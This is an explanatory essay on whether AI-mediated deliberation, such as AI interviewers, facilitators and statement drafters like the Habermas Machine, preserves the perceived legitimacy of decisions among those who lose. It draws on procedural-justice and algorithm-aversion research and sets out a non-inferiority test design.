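# Does AI mediation of group deliberation preserve the perceived legitimacy of outcomes?

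## Why people accept decisions they did not want

AI-mediated deliberation is group decision-making in which AI works between the participants, or between their views and the outcome. The AI is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write. Interest in AI mediation grew out of what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma, which is that a process can rarely include very many people, count them all equally and have them think the question through. A referendum includes everyone and counts every vote equally but requires no discussion, while a citizens' assembly discusses for days but seats one or two hundred people at most. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models might ease this trade-off, since they can take in far more opinions than a human chair could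 read.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its high street to cars. The council chooses sixty residents by lot to consider the question on everyone's behalf. Such a group is called a mini-public. Before the first meeting, an AI interviewer phones each resident to ask how they use the street. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built an interviewer of this kind that held 45-minute spoken conversations with people about their lives and their views on employment policy. At the meeting, an AI facilitator, a language model that guides the live discussion, keeps people on the subject and invites quieter residents to speak. Afterwards, a drafter writes a group statement, a text meant to express what the sixty can jointly endorse. An aggregator works out which of several drafts most of them would prefer, or sorts comments from the rest of the town. One system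 can do several of these jobs. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, both drafts statements and chooses among them. The term AI mediation covers all of these uses.

The council closes the street. A shopkeeper among the sixty had argued for keeping the cars. She may think the decision is a mistake but that the town reached it properly, in which case she will complain and rearrange her deliveries. Or she may think the process was a sham and go to court. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's acceptance of a decision when their preferred option lost. Democracies need it because nearly every decision has losers.

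Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority made a decision properly and that the decision deserves acceptance, whether or not one likes it. Surveys can measure this belief, but they can't establish whether the authority really acted properly. Lawyers and philosophers judge that by other tests, such as whether the body had the authority to decide, followed its rules, and treated people as equals. People can be satisfied with a consultation that a skilful organiser rigged, and a losing side can denounce a vote that was counted scrupulously. AI can also mislead people about legitimacy, because they may accept a machine's draft on the assumption that computers are impartial. A survey would then show high perceived legitimacy even though nobody had judged the process.

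### Control over what the decision-maker hears

Research on why losers accept decisions began with mock trials. In 1975 the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker published *Procedural Justice*. The title is now the name of both the field and what it studies, which is the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as opposed to the fairness of the decision itself. Thibaut and Walker compared two kinds of trial. In the "adversary" version, each side's lawyer presents that side's evidence. In the "inquisitorial" version, the judge or a court investigator gathers and presents the evidence for both sides.

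Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of the book describes its experiments. In one, students played people accused of illegal business espionage. The researchers led some to believe they were guilty and others innocent, tried them under one system or the other, announced a verdict and asked how fair the proceedings had been. Participants and observers both favoured the adversary trial. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also favoured it when they could choose among procedures, although French and German courts work differently.

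Another experiment tested which features of the adversary trial people liked. An adversary trial has two lawyers rather than one, each lawyer is on the client's side rather than the court's, and the client chooses the lawyer. Each feature raised participants' satisfaction by the same amount, but only the presence of two lawyers affected observers' satisfaction. People with something at stake evidently cared about having their own lawyer, while observers were content if both sides were represented.

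Thibaut and Walker concluded that fairness depended on how a procedure distributes control. Process control is influence over what the decision-maker hears, and decision control (some papers call it "outcome control") is influence over the decision itself. Disputants whose interests clashed were often willing to hand the decision to a third party, but they preferred procedures that let them control the presentation of evidence. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976) report in *Procedure* that the two kinds of control affected people's preferences independently. They also report that people in the judge's position cared more than the disputants did about controlling the decision, and less about whether the disputants controlled the evidence. Organisers who design a process to suit themselves will therefore tend to undervalue the control participants want most, which is control over what the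 decision-maker hears.

Thibaut and Walker offered an instrumental explanation, that people want to control the evidence because it shapes the result. Their later article, "A Theory of Procedure", argued that the right distribution of control depends on the kind of dispute. Sevier's *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (2020) recounts their division between "cognitive conflicts", which are mainly about what is true, and "conflicts of interest". They favoured giving a neutral third party control over both the evidence and the decision in cognitive conflicts, but wanted the parties to present their own case in conflicts of interest. Most public questions mix the two, as when a town has to establish how much traffic the high street carries and decide who should bear the cost of moving it.

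Diamond and Zeisel admired the experiments but doubted how widely the results applied. The participants were students, who may be less willing than other adults to give power to a third party. The early studies did not allow compromise, which is how most real disputes end. The laboratory version of an inquisitorial trial was also at times a parody of European practice, where lawyers also suggest evidence and ask questions. The experiments provide better evidence that people prefer to present their own case than they do for any ranking of legal systems.

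### Six rules, and a theory about standing

Control was too narrow a basis for everything people mean by a fair procedure, and in 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader one. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework*, cite his rules as one example of the many further influences on perceived fairness that researchers proposed after Thibaut and Walker. There are six:

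- Consistency: the procedure treats all people alike, and does so over time.
- Bias suppression: those who decide keep self-interest and fixed opinions out of it.
- Accuracy: the decision rests on good information.
- Correctability: people have a way to get mistakes reversed.
- Representativeness: the process reflects the concerns of all the groups that it affects.
- Ethicality: the procedure respects ordinary moral standards, and so excludes deception or prying.

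Leventhal thought that people weigh the rules differently in different situations, so the list does not settle what happens when the rules conflict. For example, a facilitator might give a hesitant speaker extra time for the sake of representativeness, and a fluent speaker might complain that this is inconsistent.

In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people care about procedures largely because they infer their place in a group from how they are treated. Smith et al. (1998) explained this in terms of social identity, arguing that people learn about themselves from groups and the authorities that represent them. An official who hears someone out shows that person, and everyone watching, that this is a member whose opinion counts, while cutting the person off conveys the opposite, whatever the ruling.

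On this account, known as the group-value model, people look for four things in an authority. Voice is the chance to state one's view before a decision and have it considered. Neutrality is even-handed, consistent treatment of all sides. Respect is the courtesy due to a full member of the group. Trustworthiness means that people believe the authority acts in good faith and cares about those affected. The model has practical appeal because authorities can treat all parties well even though, as Tyler, Lind and Huo (2000) observe in *Cultural Values and Authority Relations*, they can seldom give all of them what they want.

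The two explanations differ on whether people should value a hearing held after the decision. Such a hearing is worthless if people value it only as a means of influencing the result, but it should still be worth something if it also conveys standing. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in an experiment published in 1990. They gave 179 undergraduates a task with a performance goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could give it only afterwards, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who had no say. The students' sense of control accounted for part, but not all, of the benefit of voice.

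Both explanations are partly right. Influence matters, since early voice did better than late voice, but something else matters too. The experiment concerned a small work goal set by a stranger, and it mainly measured perceived fairness rather than willingness to live with a decision that hurts. Even so, the result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants fairness ratings to track real fairness, because the late speakers gave credit for a hearing that could not change their goal. The legal scholar Robert MacCoun has warned that the taste for fair procedures leaves people open to manipulation. People respond less favourably to an authority once they discover that it asked for their views and ignored them.

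Under the standing explanation, people can infer their place in a group from how an authority treats them only if they regard the group as theirs. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, examined this using 221 accounts of conflicts with a supervisor of a different ethnic background, from members of four ethnically based unions at a public-sector organisation in the United States. Among employees who identified strongly with the organisation, fair treatment predicted acceptance of the supervisor's decision about twice as strongly as a favourable outcome did (standardised coefficients of 0.54 and 0.26). Among those who identified weakly, a favourable outcome was the stronger predictor (0.42, compared with 0.32 for fair treatment). Strong attachment to one's own ethnic group did not reduce the importance of fair treatment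 as long as attachment to the organisation was also strong.

Only 29 per cent of those who received the questionnaire returned it. For acceptance, the shift in the weight of outcomes was statistically reliable, but the shift in the weight of treatment was not. Other work is consistent with this pattern, however. Ståhl et al. (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, cite their earlier finding that the fairness of a procedure affected people's reactions to an authority from their own group, but generally not to one from another group.

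### The weight of the outcome

Much writing on AI and deliberation treats it as settled that fair procedures lead people to accept decisions they did not want. Fulay and colleagues, for example, state that losers' consent depends more on perceived procedural fairness than on outcomes. The most serious challenge to that belief comes from a Swedish group. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) point out that research on procedural fairness often fails to separate how an authority actually decides from how fair people think the procedure was. The survey of union members has this weakness. Each employee looked back on a dispute and rated the supervisor's conduct, the outcome and their own acceptance on one form, so someone still angry about the result may well have marked down all three. Experiments that change the procedure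 itself avoid this problem, but they are scarce. In 2009, the Swedish group reviewed 500 journal articles on the subject and found 52 that experimentally varied the procedure, of which three measured acceptance of the decision.

Their own study drew on 27 experimental comparisons. In 18, people read about a policy decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools, and imagined that it would affect them. The other nine took place in high schools, where the researchers gave each class real money, about $290 on average, which it could donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. In every experiment, people first stated their preferred outcome. They then learned what the decision was and how it had been made, and rated on seven-point scales how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the result. Outcome favourability means how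 far the decision matched the stated preference, whether or not that preference was self-interested. If a congestion tax passes, the outcome is as unfavourable for someone who opposed it because it burdens poor drivers as for someone who opposed it out of self-interest.

The researchers analyzed how the procedure and winning affect people's willingness to accept a decision. A better procedure can make the process seem fairer, which can make people more willing to accept the decision. Winning can increase their willingness directly, and also indirectly by making the process seem fairer. The researchers put every variable on a scale from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.1 is a tenth of the scale.

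In an experiment on religious symbols with 312 adults, getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance of the decision about four times as much as letting citizens decide by referendum rather than leaving it to expert administrators. The referendum raised the perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.285, and moving from the bottom to the top of the fairness scale was associated with a 0.378 rise in acceptance. The referendum's indirect effect through perceived fairness was therefore 0.108 (0.285 × 0.378). Its direct effect was negligible (−0.011), for a total of 0.097. Getting the preferred outcome also raised perceived fairness, by 0.196, for an indirect effect of 0.074 (0.196 × 0.378). Its direct effect was 0.323, for a total of 0.397.

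| What the researchers varied | People | Effect of procedure on perceived fairness | Total effect of procedure on acceptance | Total effect of winning on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School ban on religious symbols: referendum rather than experts | 312 | 0.285 | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Class money: expert decision with voice rather than without | 118 | 0.166 | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.177 |
| Class money: neutral rather than biased conduct of a vote | 210 | 0.102 | 0.135 | 0.249 |
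| Local ban on begging: referendum rather than elected council | 1,001 | 0.123 | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.416 |

Winning had a larger total effect on acceptance than procedure did in all 27 comparisons, and the total effect of procedure was statistically significant in only seven. Winning also raised perceived fairness in 25 of the comparisons. The last row of the table shows a later check on a random sample of Swedish adults, using a question that was then prominent in national politics.

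Giving students a say before an expert decided made the process seem fairer to them but barely changed their acceptance of the decision. Neutrality had a larger effect. In the biased condition, the experimenter sided with the option that had lost the vote and forced the class to vote again. Of the twelve comparisons that varied how one type of procedure was conducted, only this one showed a significant total effect on acceptance. The sample was a small number of school classes, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that a mediator's visible bias would reduce acceptance more than giving people a hearing would increase it.

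Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, reply that the Swedish group set the wrong standard. They argue that a participatory process should be judged by whether losers view it more favourably than they would have viewed a decision by their representatives, not by whether it makes them as content as winners. In all twelve experiments they analysed, conducted in the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 participants, people judged a participatory process fairer than a representative one, even when the outcome went against them. Nine of the twelve data sets came from Esaiasson's group, so the disagreement is largely about how to interpret shared evidence. The reply is persuasive on fairness, but it does not show that losers became more willing to accept the decision, which was what Esaiasson and colleagues had asked.

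In an older review of 45 samples, Brockner and Wiesenfeld concluded that a fair procedure improves people's reactions most when the outcome is bad. If so, an average over winners and losers would understate how much a fair procedure improves losers' reactions. Esaiasson and colleagues looked for this interaction between procedure and outcome and did not find it. The results may differ because most research on procedural justice concerns an authority dealing with one person, such as an applicant for a building permit, whereas the Swedish experiments concerned policies that bind many people at once, as public deliberations usually do.

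The size of the contrast also matters. The experiments compared winning with losing, the full range of outcomes on a yes-or-no question. Most of them compared one respectable procedure with another, since Swedes have no reason to object strongly to an elected council. Comparing a fair process with a corrupt one would be more likely to show an effect of procedure, and the experiment with the forced second vote came closest to such a comparison. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude only that an authority that already decides decently has little to gain, on a particular controversial decision, from improving its procedures. They allow that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over the long run. Lind and Tyler had also held that procedure affects attitudes to institutions more than attitudes to specific outcomes.

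In the high street case, a well-run AI-mediated process will probably improve the shopkeeper's opinion of how the council decided, but it may do little to reconcile her to the closure. If she thinks the process favours the other side, it could do real damage.

### What a machine mediator would have to provide

To give people a voice, a machine must take in what they say before the decision and pass it on to whoever decides. Passing it on is harder than reading it, because Thibaut and Walker's participants wanted to present their own case, and a language model that summarises sixty interviews takes some of that control away from the people interviewed. The model fills the role of the court's investigator in an inquisitorial trial, who gathers the evidence for both sides and chooses how to present it. To restore process control, the designer would have to let each participant see and change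 the system's summary of their words before it is passed on. This step matters because, as the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley suggests, people might rate a courteous interviewer as fair even if nobody uses the transcripts.

A neutral system must give equal care to every opinion, whichever side it supports and however well its author writes. It must also avoid steering, which is a measurable push towards one outcome, whether or not anyone intended it. Participants can notice whom a human chair interrupts, but they cannot watch a language model in the same way, and Tessler and colleagues accept that its opacity and unpredictability can undermine the legitimacy of what it produces. They propose building explicit fairness rules into the mediator, such as a stated method for combining people's rankings of the drafts, and monitoring whether it follows them. The Swedish experiments found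 that people judge the same procedure to be less fair when they lose, and this effect would remain even if a mediator passed every such check. Complaints of bias from the losing side and satisfaction on the winning side are therefore both weak evidence about whether the mediator steered the group.

Trustworthy authority is the hardest to supply, because it concerns motives. People trust a mediator when they believe it means well by them, and it is unclear what would justify that belief about a program. A language model can easily be polite to everyone, so its politeness may reveal nothing about a particular person's standing. The group-value model adds a further difficulty, since a machine is not a member of anyone's town or union. If people react to it as they do to an authority from outside their group, even scrupulous treatment may matter little to them. Some may take the use of a machine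 as a sign that nobody thought them worth a human being's time. This could be one source of the AI penalty, the drop in people's willingness to take part, or in the quality they expect, when they learn that AI rather than humans performs a task. The good faith would then have to come from the people who choose and oversee the system. In the town, the council would have to choose the system openly, residents would need an official they can name and question, and someone would need the power to overrule the draft when the shopkeeper shows that it has misreported her.

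## Setting a test for whether legitimacy is preserved

The council in the high street case would like to tell residents that using AI did not reduce the legitimacy of the process. To test that claim, it must decide before the first interview which alternative to compare the AI-mediated process with, what to ask people, whose answers count most and how large a loss of legitimacy it would tolerate. If it waits until the answers are in, it can nearly always find a comparison in which the system did well.

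### Preserved compared with what

Suppose residents on the losing side would rate the fairness of the process at 3 out of 7 if the council decided alone, 4 if an AI system mediated and 4.6 if a trained person mediated. Switching to AI mediation would then be a gain for a council that used to decide alone but a loss for one that used to hire human mediators, even though residents of both would rate the AI-mediated process at 4.

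The natural test of an AI mediator is to compare it with a human one, but the result depends on how good the human is. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, which introduced the Habermas Machine, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) put people in groups of six and randomly picked one member of each group to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. But they were not professionals and never revised a draft in response to criticism, so they are easier to match than an experienced chair.

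Another option is to compare AI mediation with unmediated discussion. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, with groups of three who divided money among charities. They reasoned that hardly anyone pays a professional to run a five-minute meeting, so in practice AI would replace an unfacilitated chat. That holds for a staff meeting but not for a citizens' assembly, which normally has human facilitators. "Unmediated" meant free conversation in the charity study, but in the Habermas Machine experiments it meant reading and rating one another's written opinions. The second comparison shows what AI mediation adds to learning other people's views, but not what it adds to talking with them.

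A referendum gives residents decision control, which a consultation leaves with the council. An AI-mediated consultation could therefore seem less legitimate than a referendum even if nobody minded the AI. To isolate the effect of the AI, the council would have to end both processes the same way, either with a residents' vote or with its own decision.

No consultation is usually the easiest comparison to beat, though the size of the gain varies. In three of the experiments that Werner and Marien analysed, Dutch respondents watched a short cartoon about a decision in their municipality. In one version the council decided, and in the other, 40 randomly chosen residents discussed the question for a day and the municipality carried out the majority's choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the residents' forum raised perceived fairness by 0.09 when the issue was a reception centre for asylum seekers,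 by 0.24 when it was whether to pay for more police or more social workers, and by 0.07 when it was which of those two services to cut. The largest gain was more than three times the smallest, so a trial on an easy topic is a poor guide to how the procedure will do on a hard one.

Werner and Marien favour existing practice as the benchmark, and this suits AI mediation too, which should be compared with whatever the organiser would otherwise have done. Both processes should offer the same information, time and chance to criticise a draft. They should also announce the result in the same words, because a difference in the announcement could easily be mistaken for an effect of the mediator. In a survey experiment whose supplement includes *S.I. 6 Effects on losers*, people on the losing side gave the decision an average fairness rating of 3.74, and those who saw a generic "good loser" message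 rated it 0.35 points higher.

### What to ask

Evidence of perceived legitimacy has to come from the people whose perceptions are in question. In *AI in Deliberative Democracy*, Valtenbergs and Östling assessed the legitimacy of 27 AI-supported platforms by examining their features and surveying the organisations that run them. That approach can show whether outsiders can audit a platform, but not whether its users think it is fair.

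Five measures cover most of what the council needs to know. For four of them, existing studies include usable questions that people answer by marking how strongly they agree.

| Measure | Sample item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | "The process was fair" | Werner and Marien |
| Trust in the process | "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process" | Fulay and colleagues |
| Feeling heard | "I felt heard and understood during the discussion" | Parisi and colleagues |
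| Willingness to comply | "Even if I disagreed with certain proposal decisions, I would still adhere to them" | Fulay and colleagues |
| Actual compliance | None: the council has to observe what people do | |

Werner and Marien also list two items that separate the kinds of control described earlier: "People like me could state their opinions" and "People like me could influence the decision". Both are worth including, because an AI interviewer might leave people satisfied that they had their say but doubtful that it mattered.

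One question per measure is too few, since its wording may be flawed. Fulay and colleagues used three items to measure feeling heard. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of related items, was only 0.55, compared with 0.93 for their five items on willingness to abide by decisions. They suspected that a badly worded negative statement caused the low score.

Actual compliance matters because people can easily promise to comply and then not do so. But compliance is informative only where people have a choice. Once bollards block the high street, every driver obeys, whatever they think of the decision. The council would learn more from whether the shopkeeper appeals, signs a petition to reopen the street or turns up to the next consultation. It should also check again after several months, because Tessler and colleagues, in their 2026 review, leave open whether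 people will go on accepting a proposal if they never built up trust by talking to one another directly.

Satisfaction is easier to measure than any of this, and organisers often use it instead. But a general question about satisfaction mixes the process with the result, and the shopkeeper may be dissatisfied with a closure that she thinks the town decided properly. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports satisfaction with the process and with the outcome separately. Even so, people can be satisfied with a pleasant meeting and see no reason to defer to its conclusion. Satisfaction scores also tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In the charity study the average was 4.5 out of 5 with and without a facilitator, which leaves little room for one process to score higher than another.

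A preference for one statement over another is even weaker evidence, because people can prefer the better of two texts and accept neither. Endorsement, the other common measure in this research, is ambiguous. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues asked participants whether they personally agreed with each group statement. As they acknowledge, someone may endorse a statement because it matches their view or because they think it came out of a fair discussion. Someone may also endorse every sentence of a text that records both sides accurately and still refuse to accept that it settles the matter. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws on critics of the Habermas Machine to argue that participants must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them, and a high endorsement score does not show that they could.

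### Why losers need their own analysis

Winners have little reason to question a process that gave them what they wanted. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) reports two survey experiments in which people accepted a decision much more readily when it went their way, while having influence over it generally made no difference. Averaging winners with losers can therefore hide a drop in acceptance among losers. If AI mediation lowered losers' acceptance by 0.3 standard deviations and didn't change winners', and losers made up 40 per cent of participants, the average would fall by only 0.12.

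An average can also understate the benefit to losers. In the Swedish survey experiment with 1,001 adults, a participatory process raised perceived fairness by 0.12 compared with a decision by elected representatives. The gain was 0.20 among losers and 0.06 among winners (Werner and Marien, appendix). Losers under the participatory process still rated fairness 0.19 lower than winners did, so the conclusion here also depends on whether they are compared with those winners or with losers when representatives decided.

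The appendix shows no reliable difference between losers' and winners' reactions in the other experiments, although its figures for one of them appear to repeat those for another. So losers don't always react differently from winners, but an organiser can't know in advance whether they will.

Analysing losers separately from winners can bias the comparison between mediators, because the mediator may affect who loses. If an AI system drafts a compromise that wins over the moderates, only the most determined opponents will remain. Comparing them with the losers from a human-mediated process would make the AI look worse than it is. The council can avoid this by recording every participant's preferred option beforehand, assigning groups to an AI or a human mediator at random, and announcing one decision for the whole town. Everyone who had wanted to keep the cars then counts as a loser, whichever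 mediator they had. Fulay and colleagues avoided the problem in the laboratory by showing every participant a decision that went against them.

### How large a loss to tolerate

Finding no statistically significant difference between two averages doesn't show that nothing was lost, although many evaluations conclude that it does. The smaller the study, the more likely it is to miss a real difference. Suppose the council splits its sixty residents into twelve groups of five, gives half the groups an AI mediator, and finds two losers in each group. It would be comparing 12 losers from the AI-mediated groups with 12 from the other groups. If AI mediation lowered acceptance by 0.2 standard deviations, a conventional test would detect the drop about 8 per cent of the time. It would miss even a drop of 0.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a survey measure, about half the time.

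The same caution applies to published findings of no difference. Tessler and colleagues cite work by Gelauff et al. (2023) in which participants rated AI-moderated discussions as highly as human-moderated ones, for example on whether the group had considered opposing arguments. Such a result shows that legitimacy was preserved only if any drop the study could have missed is too small to matter.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to check that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not unacceptably worse than the standard one. The organiser first sets a margin, the largest loss that would still count as preservation. The starting assumption is that AI mediation is worse by at least that margin, and it passes only if the data rule this out. The analyst subtracts the losers' average under the comparison process from their average under AI mediation and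 calculates a confidence interval for the difference. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, AI mediation passes if the lower end of the interval is above −0.2 and fails if the whole interval is below −0.2. If the interval includes −0.2, the result is inconclusive.

The number of losers needed in each arm of the trial, if every loser's answer were independent, is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

where d is the margin in standard deviations. For a one-sided 5 per cent test, z₁ is 1.645. For 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of passing if the two processes really are equal, z₂ is 0.842. A margin of 0.2 then gives

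n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.2² = 2 × 6.185 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 309

or about 310 losers per arm.

Answers from people in the same group are not independent, because they shared a discussion and a mediator. The usual correction multiplies the required number of losers by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of losers in each group and r is the correlation between their answers. With two losers per group and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.1, which raises the requirement from 310 losers to 341 in each arm. That takes 171 groups of five, or 855 people per arm and 1,710 in all.

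A real trial would also have to deal with groups that have no losers and people who leave. In the main Habermas Machine experiments, members started out on the same side of the question in about 23 per cent of the discussions, so those groups had no losers. Parisi and colleagues recruited 796 people for their larger study and kept 675, because they dropped a whole group whenever one member quit. That rule would be risky in a test of legitimacy, since people who walk out in disgust are among those whose answers matter most. The organiser should try to survey people who quit.

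The calculation also assumes that AI mediation doesn't lower acceptance at all. If it truly lowers acceptance by 0.1 standard deviations, which would be within the margin, the trial needs four times as many people to have the same chance of passing. A single town can't run a trial that large, but several councils could pool their results, or a national body could run the trial online before any town relies on the system.

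The margin of 0.2 standard deviations is a judgement about how large a loss matters, and the organiser should defend it. If losers' fairness ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin is 0.3 points, or 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1 that Werner and Marien use. In their twelve experiments, participatory procedures raised perceived fairness by between 0.07 and 0.27. A loss of 0.05 would cancel most of the smallest gain but less than a fifth of the largest. A stricter margin makes sense where consultation brings only a small benefit, but halving the margin quadruples the sample needed.

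Careless measurement makes this test easier to pass, whereas it makes success harder in a conventional trial, because noise in the answers shrinks differences relative to their spread. If the true fall in losers' sense of being heard were 0.25 standard deviations, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.55 would show a fall of only about 0.19 (0.25 × √0.55), just inside the margin. The council should therefore choose its main measure in advance, preferably losers' willingness to comply, and pilot the questions first.

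### What the main studies measured

None of the three main experiments on AI mediation used a non-inferiority test of losers' acceptance or recorded whether losers complied. Participants had little to comply with. The Habermas Machine's groups wrote statements rather than making decisions, Fulay and colleagues simulated their policy decisions, and participants in the charity study allocated real money but had nothing further to do. Parisi and colleagues write that participants reported greater trust in the process, but their questionnaire has no item on trust.

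| Study | Compared AI mediation with | Measures reported | Measures missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler, Bakker and colleagues | Non-professional human mediators; reading others' opinions | Preference for and endorsement of statements, their quality, changes of position, felt impact, unwanted pressure, liking the process | Trust in the process, willingness to comply, actual compliance |
| Parisi and colleagues | Discussion without a facilitator | Satisfaction with the outcome, feeling heard, group effectiveness, preferred facilitator | Fairness, trust in the process, willingness to comply, actual compliance |
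| Fulay and colleagues | The same vote without an AI interview or a display of others' views | Trust in the process, feeling heard, understanding of the decision, willingness to comply | A direct rating of fairness, actual compliance |

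## Choosing which tasks to give to the AI

Once the council has settled its test, it must decide which tasks to give to the AI, since residents may accept it in one role and object to it in another. The trials of AI mediation offer little guidance on this choice because each tested one system on a fixed set of tasks. Older research compares how people react to the same job done by a human and by an algorithm, meaning a computer program that reaches a decision without human intervention. In a typical experiment, everyone reads about the same decision, but some people are told that a person made it and others that an algorithm did.

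### Aversion and appreciation

Two of the best-known findings seem to contradict each other. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", the tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm performs better. As MIT's *How we really judge AI* summarises it, people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's advice over advice from other people.

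Both can be true if people trust an algorithm until they see it fail. Lee (2018) suggests in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* that an error is so damaging because people assume an algorithm can't learn from its mistakes. Errors are easy to spot in a town meeting. If the AI's summary wrongly lists the shopkeeper as a supporter of the closure, she and everyone who heard her speak will notice, and they might be less forgiving than if a clerk had made the same mistake.

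Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the conflicting results with a meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which covered 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan (2025). People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and that the task did not need to account for individual circumstances. Otherwise they preferred humans, by half a standard deviation on average. Appreciation of AI was stronger in studies of attitudes than of behaviour, so a survey may overstate how readily residents will go along with an AI system.

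Counting votes meets both conditions for preferring AI, but listening to the shopkeeper explain why her deliveries can't move to the evening does not meet the second. Summarising sixty interviews is harder to classify, because a language model can read them all in seconds but each resident wants individual attention.

### Mechanical and human tasks

Lee had drawn a similar distinction some years earlier. In September 2016 she had 228 people in the United States each read a short account of one of four management decisions, made by either a manager or an algorithm. Lee classed two of the decisions as requiring mechanical skills and two as requiring human skills. In a pilot, 21 people had judged that algorithms would do the mechanical tasks slightly better than managers and the human tasks worse. Participants in the main study rated the decision's fairness from 1 to 7.

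| Decision | Type of task | Fairness with a manager | Fairness with an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning factory maintenance | Mechanical | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Scheduling café shifts | Mechanical | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Selecting job applicants for interview | Human | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating staff from recorded calls | Human | 6.11 | 3.39 |

Participants thought algorithms were less fair than people at the human tasks, although Lee had predicted the reverse because algorithms have no favourites. They doubted that an algorithm could recognise a good candidate whose application lacked the right keywords, or interpret an employee's tone of voice, and they described evaluation by a machine as dehumanising.

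The differences on the mechanical tasks were not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that people didn't mind the algorithm. Each version of each story had fewer than 30 readers on average, and Lee's standard errors are consistent with a drop in fairness of up to about 0.9 points for maintenance and 1.3 for shifts. The shift schedule also scored badly whoever drew it up, because the worker got only a few hours' notice, so matching the decision-maker to the task doesn't make people accept a decision they think is unreasonable.

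Some of the beliefs Lee recorded are out of date. A language model can now interpret a whole application letter, so people may feel differently about using one in hiring. Resentment at being judged by a machine may last longer, because it doesn't depend on how well the machine judges.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) drew a related distinction between objective and subjective tasks. They reported more trust in algorithms for objective tasks, but also found that emphasising the quantitative side of a task increased trust, as Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia note in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025), a meta-analysis of ways to reduce algorithm aversion, lists more objective framing among the approaches most worth testing.

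An organiser could easily misuse this finding. If the council told residents that the system "measures" opinion in the town, residents would probably trust it more, even though the system would still have to select which opinions to emphasise.

### The complaint about lost context

Much of the research on algorithm aversion and appreciation examines whether people would use an algorithm's advice, but residents have to live with a system that the council chooses. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) studied how algorithms are seen by the people they evaluate.

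In Newman and colleagues' first experiment, 199 online workers read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff. They rated the process 4.21 out of 7 for fairness when an algorithm chose the employees and 4.92 when managers did. Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers (about 7.5 compared with 6) but gave less consideration to qualities such as leadership and attitude. Newman and colleagues call this perceived "reductionism". People expect an algorithm to turn them into numbers and lose the context needed to make sense of those numbers.

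The complaint persisted even when people could supply the context themselves. In another experiment, 197 students read about a performance review in which employees recorded a video to explain their year's results. The students rated the review 3.87 when an algorithm assessed the video and the figures, and 4.35 when a manager did. A long and attentive AI interview may therefore not reassure the shopkeeper if she expects the system to reduce her answers to "concerned about deliveries".

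The gap was much smaller in a real workplace. Newman and colleagues told 1,654 employees of a large university, who already knew that changes were coming, about a possible new process for deciding on promotions, layoffs and pay. The employees rated the fairness of an algorithm at 3.35 and of a human resources team at 3.52, a difference of only 0.11 standard deviations. Ratings depended more on what the process took into account. Emphasising numbers, such as hours worked, rather than qualities lowered perceived fairness by 0.28 points, for both the human team and the algorithm. Only about one in six of the invited employees took part, but the result suggests that residents might also dislike a human clerk's report that 34 people mentioned parking and 12 mentioned deliveries. The council can address part of the complaint by changing the form of the summary, whoever writes it.

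Newman and colleagues also tested mixtures of human and algorithmic judgement by giving 189 participants a story about annual bonuses. In one version, an algorithm set the bonuses and staff could adjust them by up to 10 per cent. In another, staff made the decision and could consult an algorithm. People rated the algorithm-led processes 0.47 standard deviations less fair than the human-led ones, and letting staff make small adjustments did not move a process out of the algorithm-led group. If the same holds for a group statement, a council's process will seem less fair when an official edits an AI draft than when residents write the draft and ask the AI for comments.

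### A hearing before a machine

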